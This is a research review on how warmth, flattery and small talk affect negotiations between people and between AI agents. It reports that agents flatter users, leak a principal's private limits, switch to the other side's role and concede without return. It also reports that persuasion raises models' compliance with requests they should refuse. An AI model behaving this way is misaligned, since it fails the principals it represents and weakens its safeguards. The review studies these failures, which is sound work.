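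Warm wording did much less in the sugar bowl experiment. Sellers enjoyed dealing with warm and tough buyers about equally and were no more eager to have the warm ones as partners in a future negotiation. The warm buyers did want to team up with their sellers, even though they were less satisfied with the price they had paid. Being friendly seems to have made them like the sellers more.

Subjective value can be worth money later, since people who trust each other may find the next deal easier. Nadler cites Jason Johnston and Joel Waldfogel's study of thousands of civil lawsuits, in which cases settled faster and went to trial less often when the opposing lawyers had faced each other before. But a pleasant negotiation can lead someone to overlook a poor price.

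### Evidence that charm can win concessions

Warmth does win concessions in some studies. Steinel and colleagues repeated the phone sale with 87 students, but varied whether the buyer's emotion was about the offer or the student. The students again conceded more to an angry buyer than to a happy one when the emotion was about the offer. But they conceded more to the happy buyer when the messages were about them, such as "This person makes me really angry" or "I am happy with this person".

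The explanation is again that a buyer who is delighted with the price reveals that he could have paid more. Praising the seller reveals nothing about the buyer's limit, so it may avoid the disadvantage of seeming easily satisfied. But this experiment had no neutral messages, so the students may have been punishing the personal attack rather than rewarding the compliment.

According to a summary by Steinel and colleagues, Shirli Kopelman, Ashleigh Rosette and Leigh Thompson found that people were less likely to make a deal or concede when the other side showed negative rather than positive emotion. This held in a face-to-face dispute, a take-it-or-leave-it offer and a negotiation over a fixed sum. The research is good evidence against being unpleasant, but it has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show that a charming negotiator does better than a calm, businesslike one.

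The claim that charm extracts concessions from people has only weak support. Friendly contact helps people reach agreement, but on price alone, warm wording did worse than firm wording. The best evidence for the claim may be an older study by Ian Morley and Geoffrey Stephenson, cited by Drolet and Morris. In simulated talks between a union and management, negotiators in a strong position were more generous in person than over the telephone. They could talk in both cases, so the extra generosity seems to have come from seeing the other person, which isn't possible in a negotiation by text.

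## Why a counterparty's tone can change what a language model offers

A counterparty's compliments are part of the text a language model responds to, so they can change its next offer whether or not the model feels anything. It is harder to explain why they would move the offer in the counterparty's favour. The model might be imitating friendly people, or its training might have rewarded agreeable replies. It might lose track of which side it represents, or concede too readily. Emotional text might also affect its decisions. Researchers have studied confusion about sides and overly ready concessions in negotiations, but without comparing a warm counterparty with a neutral one. The evidence for the other explanations comes from experiments with chatbots and shopping agents.

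### Imitating friendly people

Language models learn from human writing, in which kind messages usually get kind replies and people who get along tend to help each other. A model that has learned this pattern may make a concession when a negotiation is friendly.

The effect of imitation on price is less clear. If models copied how people really haggle, a warm buyer should pay more, as in the sugar bowl experiment by Jeong and colleagues. But models learn from novels and advice columns as well as from records of real haggling. Most people wrongly expect a warm message to get a better price, and their writing may reflect that belief.

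The best evidence that a friendly style comes with other changes in a model's behavior is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, making them sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

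The warm models made more mistakes than the original models. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35% on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

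Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that Llama-8b's general knowledge score dropped. Warmth training therefore had not simply made the models less capable.

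Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Warmth and honesty often conflict in human writing, as when someone softens bad news for a friend, and a model may learn from this to be less honest when it writes warmly. People who rate models' replies may also reward warmth over correctness. The experiments do not show which cause matters more.

These experiments tested models that were made warm themselves, not models whose counterparty was warm towards them. For the results to explain a concession, the counterparty's friendliness would have to make the agent adopt a warm style, and that style would have to make it concede more on price. Ibrahim and colleagues tested neither step in a negotiation. However, the principal can also make the agent warm through its instructions. When the researchers put instructions to be warm in the system prompt instead of training the models, accuracy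 also tended to fall, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. This is a reason to check agents such as xAI's Haggle Bot, whose instructions call for a warm tone.

When users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap between the warm and original models shrank to 5.2 points. This seems to count against flattery as a trigger, but it doesn't show that models resist praise, because the gap would shrink if the warm models improved or if the originals got worse.

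### Training that rewards agreeable replies

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually refine it with preference training. People compare possible replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. Because people often prefer replies that agree with them, the scores reward agreement, as the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains. This encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy or its task. According to the survey, sycophancy in an agent can affect plans and choices as well as wording. For example, an agent may pass on only the search results that fit what the user already thinks.

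*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in assistants from several model families in 2023 and traced it partly to the human preference data. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that the problem persists. People discussed 30 different tasks with a chatbot, which tended to agree with them and flatter them in all 30. To check that people hadn't caused this by steering the chatbot during the conversation, the researchers also looked only at its replies to standard opening messages. Those replies gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it in 24 tasks, and more against it in only 2.

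Models also tend to become more sycophantic as a conversation gets longer, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). That could help a counterparty who builds rapport over a long exchange. The paper also cites research in which models agreed more with a belief stated in the first person than with the same belief stated in the third person. A supplier who writes "I think $84 is fair" uses the form that got more agreement, while the system prompt may only describe the principal's wishes.

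But all this work is about users, and a counterparty is an opponent. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that an agreeable model may concede too early or accept the other side's framing of the deal. This could explain patterns in their negotiation trials, but they did not design the trials to test it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, more confidently call the trained habit of deferring to the current speaker the root cause of agents' failures to protect their principals. However, they do not compare the same model before and after preference training, which would be the obvious way to check. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test suite for personal agents, includes counterparty messages that pressure the agent to be sycophantic. It can show whether agents give in, but not whether preference training is the reason.

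An agent that responds warmly to flattery may still concede nothing. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, and sycophantic praise, in which it compliments the user, are distinct behaviours inside the model. An agent might therefore return a supplier's compliment and still hold its price, or make a concession in a message that shows no warmth.

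Developers can also train models to resist a counterparty, but this sometimes has side effects. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by Li and Shi, the company removed some training in business skills and resisting adversarial agents because that training had contributed to dishonesty. The new model was more honest but "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating.

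### Losing track of whose side the agent is on

Chatbots normally talk to one person, the user, and try to help. In a negotiation, the agent may be talking to the person it should be bargaining against. Li and Shi argue that agents fail here because they have learned to help whoever they are talking to. In their example, an agent is selling a used car for someone who wants at least $12,000 and has asked it to keep this figure private. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the agent honestly tells him, which helps the buyer instead of the seller.

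Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, make a similar point about training. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, harmless and honest, but these goals don't settle whose interests an agent should protect. To measure the problem, Huang and colleagues had a second model read an agent's reply and try to work out the principal's private information. They calculated a leakage score:

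leakage = sum of (severity × how much the opponent could recover) ÷ sum of severities

Each piece of information has a severity from 1 to 3 and an amount recovered from 0 to 1. If a tenant's agent fully reveals her budget (severity 3) but not her moving date (severity 1), the leakage is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Average leakage was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 58% for the small model Qwen3-4B. Extra training in mathematics or storytelling did not reliably make Qwen3-4B more loyal, so an agent may not learn to protect its principal just by becoming more capable in other ways. However, an agent can also leak information through carelessness, and these scores do not separate friendly questions from other kinds.

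Some agents start speaking for the other side. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents. Customer and seller agents arranged hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, and some medical consultations were included for comparison. GPT-4o flagged completed conversations in which an agent had switched to its partner's role, and its judgements matched those of human reviewers 91% of the time. In one booking, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

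This happened in 5% to 70% of the sales conversations, depending on the model, and mostly to customer agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training data contains more examples of models working for companies than of models acting as customers. The rate was only slightly lower for models that reasoned before replying (32.8%) than for those that did not (37.7%). Telling a customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue did not solve the problem either.

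Making each agent state its role with every message worked much better, with a rate of 9%. This supports the idea that the agents were losing track of their role, since a reminder would do little for an agent that knew its role and ignored it. But the researchers tried this only with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They left out Google's models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rate, so comparing the 9% with the earlier averages exaggerates the benefit.

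Li and Shi found a similar confusion in the opposite direction. When they told agents to treat the counterparty as an adversarial stranger, the agents sometimes mistook their own principal for the counterparty and refused the principal's requests. This happened in 9 of 12 test conversations chosen to bring out the problem. When each message had a label identifying its writer, the number fell to 3.

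If role confusion explains concessions to charm, the warmth effect should shrink when messages carry such labels and grow over a long conversation. Agents in *Echoing* typically dropped their roles after about seven turns, so small talk might do harm just by lengthening the exchange. But Shekkizhar and colleagues did not vary the counterparty's tone, and GPT-5 rarely dropped its role, doing so in 2% to 10% of conversations depending on the type of deal.

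*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that the agent serves the counterparty because no one else is there to serve. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and gave some agents a simulated user they could consult in private. These agents earned 13.7% more on average than agents working alone from written instructions. The advantage disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". A single proper consultation at the start produced a gain of 7.0%, about half the full advantage.

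What the user said therefore mattered more than whether a user was present. But Pan and colleagues did not test a friendly counterparty, and even a passive user might help when the counterparty is trying to win the agent over.

### Giving the other side what it wants

A good negotiator who learns what the other side wants can ask for something in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including the price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Each had private priorities. In some runs, one or both also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

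The researchers scored each deal for each side from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal. Without the lists, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller received a list, the buyers' average rose to 0.719 and the sellers' fell to 0.402. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the buyers' gain was real but that the sellers' loss could be due to chance. Either way, knowing what the buyer wanted did not help the seller. The share of talks that ended without a deal also rose from 13% to 22%.

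The agents had not misunderstood the lists. Their written reasoning showed that they often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. To see what they did with this knowledge, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two quantities for each new offer:

concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ), over the terms the agent thinks matter to the other side

own gain = the average of s × Δ, over the agent's own top priorities

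Here Δ is the change in a term since the agent's last offer. The variable d is the agent's estimate of which way the other side wants the term to move, +1 for up and −1 for down, and s is the agent's own preferred direction, coded the same way.

Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants faster delivery, while the seller's only top priority is a higher price. Its next offer cuts the delivery time by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves the price unchanged. Its concession is 0.3 and its own gain is 0. A shrewder seller would also have raised the price.

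When agents made concessions, they typically gained almost nothing or lost out. Sellers conceded more than buyers. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. The deals came no closer to an efficient outcome, and the agents reached agreement less often when both sides had lists. The agents could describe a trade but did not build a series of offers around it.

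This experiment shows how small talk could work without flattery. A buyer who chats about her long commute and her love of leather seats tells the seller's agent what to offer her. She might weaken her position with a human seller by showing how much she wants something, like the buyer whose daughter would be thrilled with the microphone. But an agent like these sellers might give her the leather seats at no extra cost.

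If accommodation is the cause, a dry list of the buyer's wishes should work as well as a friendly chat, and praise that reveals none of those wishes should have no effect. Cosentino and colleagues didn't vary tone, so they didn't test this. They also used only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models.

### Emotional text that carries over

A counterparty may also talk about things unrelated to the deal. SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026) describes an experiment on whether emotional text can affect an agent's decisions on an unrelated task. Ziv Ben-Zion, Zohar Elyoseph, Tobias Spiller and Teddy Lazebnik published the experiment as *Inducing state anxiety in LLM agents* in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026.

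In one study, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought groceries from a simulated Walmart catalogue with a budget of $27, $54 or $108. Before 2,250 of the shopping trips, the agent read a distressing story about a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, a physical attack or military combat. Each combination of model, budget and story ran 50 times. Before another 450 trips, the agent read a neutral text, such as a description of how a two-chamber parliament works.

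The researchers scored how healthy each basket was from 0 to 1, without telling the agents about the score. The distressing stories lowered it by 0.105 on average, while neutral texts changed it by only about 0.007. All three models chose less healthy baskets after the distressing stories, with effects of 1.34 to 2.02 standard deviations, which would be very large in a study of people. But a model repeating the same task probably varies much less than different people would, which makes any change look bigger in standard deviations.

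People under stress often turn to comfort food, and the models probably learned this pattern from human writing. Carry-over may therefore be imitation, and the researchers do not claim that the models felt anxious.

The experiment shows that irrelevant text can change what an agent buys, but the agents were not bargaining with the writer of the story, and no one gained from their choices. The stories were also distressing, while a counterparty's small talk is usually pleasant. If anything, the result suggests that a supplier's account of a terrible year might influence an agent more than praise would. The larger errors that warm models made with sad users also suggest this.

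### Why a model might resist

We have good reason to expect an agent to resist charm better than a person would. Flattery works on people partly because they want to think well of themselves and are often too busy to question it. A model has no known self-esteem to flatter and does not get tired, and its principal can tell it exactly what it may accept. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that AI systems do not benefit from flattery because they have no social status or emotional needs. They also argue that sycophancy runs almost entirely from the AI to the user, because users have little reason to flatter a machine.

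That may be true of someone asking a chatbot for advice, but a supplier negotiating with a procurement agent has money to gain. The explanations above also don't require the agent to enjoy praise. Because the agent has no self-esteem, one reason flattery works on people doesn't apply to it, but the other reasons need to be tested separately.

Language models do not get tired, but they can still make poor choices. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) varied prices, ratings and persuasive cues on a realistic shopping site. The agents' choices shifted substantially, even though agents lack the mental limits that help explain human biases. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* compared models with people on tasks that included nudges such as default options and recommendations. Some models decided without looking at any information, while others paid to uncover far more than they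 needed. Giving the models examples made some of them behave more like people, but did little to reduce their sensitivity to nudges. Neither study tested flattery, but both give reason to doubt that an agent without human weaknesses will choose on the merits.

A check outside the model can enforce exact limits whatever the counterparty says, and this is the strongest part of the case for resistance. But an agent can still settle too soon at a price within those limits, as the buyer's agent did in the microphone example.

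Telling an agent precisely what its principal wants may not be enough to prevent this. In the car negotiations run by Cosentino and colleagues, the final price had little to do with how much either side cared about price. It depended much more on the first price either agent mentioned.

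## What warm agents win when both sides are AI

Most research on why a language model might give in to charm doesn't have friendly and unfriendly agents negotiate and compare their results. The closest large-scale test is a competition by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, in which AI agents held 180,098 negotiations with each other. Friendlier agents reached more deals but usually earned less from each one. Agents facing them did better on both counts, so a friendly counterparty was mostly an advantage in this competition.

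### How the competition worked

Participants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt telling an agent how to negotiate. All the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, so they differed only in their prompts. The researchers first told the model to "pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation", then gave it a role, a scenario and the participant's advice. In pilot tests, the instruction to pretend made agents follow the advice more closely.

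In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Participants then saw how their agents compared with others and could revise them. The final had 197 agents and three exercises: the sale of a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. In each exercise, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. Each agent therefore had 392 negotiations per exercise, and none could do well just by drawing weak opponents.

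In the chair sale, the seller could return the chair to a shop for $40 and the buyer could buy a similar one there for $120, so the zone of possible agreement ran from $40 to $120. The two contracts covered several issues, and each side earned points.

To measure the agents' personalities, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Dominance meant pushing for one's own interests, for example by opening with an aggressive price or using a good alternative as leverage. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and those scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

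They then fitted this equation:

agent's result = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance + error

Here b₁ is the average difference in results between two agents that are one point apart in warmth but equal in dominance. A second version of the equation added the opponent's warmth and dominance to show how agents did against warm opponents.

### More deals, smaller shares

Warm agents reached more deals in all four exercises. In the table sale, the coefficients imply that, among agents with middling dominance scores, those with a warmth score of 25 reached a deal in about 55% of negotiations and those with a score of 75 in about 77%. The effect was roughly half as strong in the other exercises. Dominance made no clear difference to the deal rate.

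The table below uses the second version of the equation. It shows roughly how results changed when one agent had 50 more points of warmth.

| Exercise | Warm agent, all negotiations | Warm agent, completed deals | Opponent, all negotiations | Opponent, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | +$13.50 | +$6 |
| Used chair | +$3 | −$1 | +$4.50 | +$1.50 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | +149 points | +41 points |
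| Rental contract | +228 points | −88 points | +325 points | +84 points |

The warm agent's $1 loss on completed chair deals is the only difference that chance could easily explain. Counting impasses as zero, agents averaged about $37 in the table sale and $28 in the chair sale, so a warm prompt was worth a fair amount over hundreds of negotiations. But it did little to predict the result of any single negotiation, since an agent's warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in earnings.

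An agent can earn less per deal and still earn more per negotiation on average by reaching more deals. In a hypothetical example, two sides have 100 points to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A warm agent reaches a deal in 80% of its negotiations and gets 45 points per deal, so it averages 0.8 × 45 = 36 points. A cold agent reaches a deal in 60% and gets 52 points per deal, so it averages 0.6 × 52 = 31.2 points.

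The warm agent may not have accepted worse terms from the same opponents. It could have averaged 45 points per deal by earning an average of 52 in the 60% of negotiations that the cold agent would also have closed and 24 in the extra 20% that only it closed, perhaps because those opponents were stubborn. The competition's figures for completed deals are ambiguous in the same way, because warm and cold agents did not close deals with the same opponents.

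But warm prompts may have made agents concede too much. Warm buyers paid more than tough ones in the sugar bowl experiment with people, and instructions to be warm can make a model less accurate. A company that tells its agent to be friendly, as xAI does with Haggle Bot, should check what it pays per deal as well as how many deals it gets.

In the two contract exercises, warm agents created more joint value on average, but only because they had fewer impasses. Among completed contracts, joint value was about the same whether an agent was warm or cold. The job contract left little room for improvement, since nearly all completed deals were worth about the same in total. Small talk also left the average score of completed deals unchanged in Nadler's car sale.

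The agents also rated how they felt about each negotiation. Warm agents got better ratings from their opponents, but again this was almost entirely because they reached more deals. In completed table sales, 50 extra points of warmth raised the rating by only about 0.02, from an average of around 5. It is unclear what such a rating means for a language model. However, when a model rated negotiations from the point of view of people who had taken part in them, its ratings correlated at 0.58 with the people's own.

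### Why more deals need not hurt the other side

In the invented example, the warm agent's opponent gets the remaining 55 points per deal and averages 0.8 × 55 = 44 points. The cold agent's opponent gets 48 per deal and averages 28.8. Warmth therefore raises the opponent's average by 15.2 points and the agent's own by only 4.8. Opponents also gained more from an agent's warmth than the agent did in the competition, though the gap was smaller.

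The opponent gains because any deal on better terms than its reservation value beats an impasse. A buyer benefits, for example, if a friendly supplier keeps the buyer's agent from walking away and they agree on a price the buyer should accept.

These gains can't show whether friendly words alone changed what any agent accepted, because warm agents in the competition were also free to make different offers. They may have closed more deals partly by asking for less, which would give opponents a sensible reason to accept, whatever the tone.

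An agent loses by accepting terms worse than its reservation value, and one of the competition's best agents got an opponent to do this.

### Therapist 2.0 and The Art of the Deal

Therapist 2.0's designer told it, "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist." The designer instructed it to sympathise with its opponents, ask about their lives and compliment them as much as it could, but also to open with an extreme price, never reveal its own limit and exploit any limit the other side let slip. GPT-4.5 rated the prompt 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. MIT Sloan reports that the agent was good at reaching deals and claiming value, created joint value and left its opponents satisfied.

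In one transcript, Therapist 2.0 asks $150 for the chair. The buyer points out that a shop has a similar one for $120, but then offers $125. Therapist 2.0 sympathises about the buyer's tight budget, asks about its plans for the chair and lowers its price a little at a time. The buyer pays $126 and gets a small cushion with the chair. That is $6 more than the shop's price, so the buyer got a worse deal unless the cushion was worth at least $6.

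Charm may not explain this mistake, since at least some agents were willing to overpay slightly even when the seller was rude. In another transcript, a different buyer made a similar mistake with a seller called The Art of the Deal, which had a prompt calling for "ruthless tactics" and scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. This seller also asked for $150, and it told the buyer, "You must be joking!" The buyer still offered $125, then went back to $120, and left when the seller insisted on $140.

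The two sellers also made different offers. Therapist 2.0 came down to $126, while The Art of the Deal stopped at $140, a price the buyer had good reason to refuse. According to MIT Sloan, opponents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, so it earned little despite its aggression.

Another agent, Mr. Nice Guy, was as warm as Therapist 2.0 but scored low on dominance. In its transcript, it asked only $100 for the chair and sold it for $80 "as a gesture of goodwill", $46 less than Therapist 2.0 got. Individual transcripts can't establish an average, but these fit the overall results. In completed chair deals, agents earned about $4 less when their opponent's dominance score was 50 points higher, and slightly more when its warmth score was 50 points higher. Combining the two traits brought no consistent bonus beyond their separate effects.

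A principal should therefore worry more about a counterparty like Therapist 2.0 than one like Mr. Nice Guy. A friendly tone can keep the principal's agent in the conversation while the counterparty pushes for a better price.

The overall winner, NegoMate, relied mainly on preparation, working through its goals, its limits and what the other side might want before it made offers. It earned the most points in the contract exercises and the second-highest ratings from its opponents. Although warm agents had done better in the preliminary round, the 157 people who entered both rounds wrote prompts for the final that were, on average, less warm and more dominant.

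### What the competition leaves open

Participants chose how warm to make their agents, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. Warm agents asked more questions, and agents that asked more questions reached more deals. Mr. Nice Guy's long prompt also included instructions on how to justify an offer and suggest ways for both sides to gain. The round robin gave every agent the same opponents, but it could not separate the effect of friendliness from that of a prompt's other advice.

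An agent could also score low on warmth without being neutral. One agent, Loser, whose only instruction was "Be the worst negotiator possible", scored zero for warmth. In its transcript, it demanded $200 for the chair and refused to lower the price. If many cold agents were insulting or deliberately bad, the results exaggerate how much friendliness helps compared with ordinary professionalism.

The underlying model is old as well. Walsh reports that the competition took place in February 2025, and the transcripts contain mistakes a competent negotiator would not make. When Mr. Nice Guy offered the chair for $100, the buyer mentioned the $120 chair at the shop and asked for a price "closer to that", which would have meant paying more. Newer agents are much better. *PieArena* (2026), a test suite based on business-school negotiation cases, found that the best language models negotiated at the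 level of MBA students.

Better agents could change the result, because warm agents gained by avoiding impasses, which were common with the old model. Between 25% and 37% of negotiations failed, depending on the exercise. If newer agents rarely miss a worthwhile deal, a warm agent can't gain much by closing more deals, but it may still earn less from each one.

The agents also met only in one-off negotiations, so the results do not cover a supplier who builds rapport over several renewals. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side is much weaker. A party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly.

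### An office market where style made little difference

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents traded with each other on Slack without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

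Some employees wanted a friendly agent. One said he would be dealing with colleagues and wanted to come across as "nice and not a haggler". Another told his agent to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, how much they sold for or how much buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the difference was not significant after Anthropic accounted for this.

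The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

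One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. When Opus represented both sides, the cowboy agent pretended to wipe away a tear, complained about the holes in his boots and got a broken folding bike for $65, down from the $75 the seller first suggested. When Haiku, a weaker model, represented the seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38. But Anthropic did not test a plain-spoken buyer with the same bike, so the emotional appeal may not have affected the price.

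The evidence that style had no effect is weaker than the evidence that the model had one. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same item sold by each, whereas each employee chose one style and kept it throughout. With only 69 people, a difference of a dollar or two could easily go undetected. Anthropic also tested aggressive instructions rather than flattery, in a market it says was not especially competitive.

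These results need not contradict the MIT competition. Friendliness helped there mainly by preventing impasses, and opponents often walked away from the most extreme agents. Anthropic's employees were trading with colleagues and probably asked for milder behaviour. Opus 4.5 may also have bargained competently regardless of its style instructions.

Employees did not seem to notice when a weaker model cost them money. They rated the fairness of deals made by Opus and Haiku almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly balanced. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A principal would probably also not notice losing a few dollars to a charming counterparty.

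### Happy and angry agents

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-chosen styles by assigning them. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) used system prompts to make buyer and seller agents happy, angry, fearful, sad, surprised or neutral, and tested every combination. The agents negotiated over 350 real products. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same model on both sides of each negotiation.

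| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average discount in completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The deal rates look low partly because half of the negotiations had no price that both sides could accept. In that half, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. The other buyers could spend up to 20% more than the retail price, so a deal was always possible for them.

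Luca and colleagues emphasise that happy buyers got more deals but smaller discounts than fearful ones. Comparing happy buyers with neutral ones is more useful here, because it shows the effect of making a businesslike agent cheerful. Happy buyers reached almost twice as many deals as neutral buyers, with a slightly larger average discount. Counting each failed negotiation as no discount, happy buyers averaged about 2.9%, neutral buyers 1.3% and fearful buyers 0.6%.

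Sellers did not lose out on average either, as their markup over the wholesale cost averaged 18.9% with happy buyers and 7.9% with neutral ones. The discount and the markup were both higher with happy buyers, probably because the two groups closed deals on different products.

Sellers lowered their prices almost three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones, much as van Kleef's students conceded more to an angry buyer. The length of the negotiations may explain some of this difference. Those with angry buyers lasted about 6 rounds and those with happy buyers nearly 14, and if sellers make their largest cuts early, a shorter negotiation will show a faster average decline. But the angry buyers rarely benefited, because 87% of their negotiations ended in rejection.

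The prompts changed the agents' bargaining instructions as well as their tone. They told happy agents to "maintain a cooperative tone while aiming for strong margins" and angry ones to respond firmly and resist aggressive requests for discounts. Luca and colleagues also ran a version that named only the emotion and got similar deal rates, but a model told to be angry may still reject offers because it is playing an angry buyer. The experiment therefore shows that an assigned emotion changes how an agent negotiates, but not how the other agent would respond if only the wording changed.

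### Assigning warmth by degrees

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose a more precise method. Researchers would give each agent a target level of warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 for each, then check its behaviour with personality tests and human ratings. They could then vary one trait while keeping the other fixed to find out how much warmth helps and when more of it stops helping. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no new results.

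People are hard to use in such experiments because they interpret instructions differently and change their behaviour when an opponent is hostile. They also struggle to be very warm and very dominant at once. An AI agent can be both more consistently and start each negotiation unaffected by the last. The same consistency would let a company run thousands of copies of an agent like Therapist 2.0.

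Researchers could also vary both sides, for example by pairing a warm, dominant seller with buyers that range from submissive to dominant and seeing which buyers give away the most. The competition's main analysis averaged over all opponents, so it could hide a few types of agent that are especially easy to exploit. Vaccaro and Curhan also suggest testing an agent that starts out warm and becomes dominant later, the change of tone that Jeong and colleagues thought might work best between people.

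Raising an agent's warmth score from 60 to 70 may change its behaviour more or less than raising it from 70 to 80, and the same score may produce different behaviour in another model. Agents with higher scores may also make more generous offers, so researchers would have to hold the offers constant to measure the effect of warmth alone.

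## How much depends on the appeal and how much on the agent that receives it

When a friendly counterparty gets a good price, the friendliness may have worked, or the agent on the other side may give good prices to anyone who asks. A principal should control which messages reach the agent if the appeal matters most, and pick a better agent if the choice of agent matters most. Finding out which matters more requires experiments that vary the appeal, the agent that receives it, or both.

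### Praise and small talk

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven classic principles of persuasion, including liking and reciprocity, on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations, they asked for things the models should refuse and compared each persuasive message with a control of similar length and tone. Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Praise had one of the smallest effects, raising compliance from 19% to 26%.

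The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, because the effects varied a great deal with how they worded each appeal. The models also sometimes noticed the flattery. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up."

Praise can therefore change what a model agrees to do, at least a little. But here the praise came from the user, whom models learn to help, and the requests went against the models' rules. The effect in a negotiation could be smaller, because a counterparty has less claim on an agent's help than a user does, or larger, because accepting a slightly worse price breaks no rule.

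*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2026) tested rapport between two AI agents. One agent opened with small talk on a topic such as digital art, and each agent sent three messages. The first agent then tried to change the second agent's mind, either on one of 434 yes-or-no questions with sensible arguments on both sides or on which of two politicians had done more good for humanity. The researchers wrote each argument once, using the same model, and reused it in every condition, so only the conversation before it changed. They ran the experiment with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, always with the same model on both sides.

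Small talk made the second agent more likely to give up its original answer. When the first agent had no instructions on how to build rapport, the rate rose by an average of 17.4 percentage points on the yes-or-no questions and 7.9 points on the politicians. Telling the first agent to offer compliments added little or nothing, with gains of 16.8 and 9.1 points. Humour, empathy and offers of help had about the same effect as compliments.

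The small talk may have worked because it made the conversation longer, rather than because it was friendly. The control conversations had no chat before the argument, so the experiment can't separate the effect of small talk from the effect of three exchanges on any topic. Models tend to become more sycophantic as conversations get longer, and a dry discussion of shipping codes might have had a similar effect.

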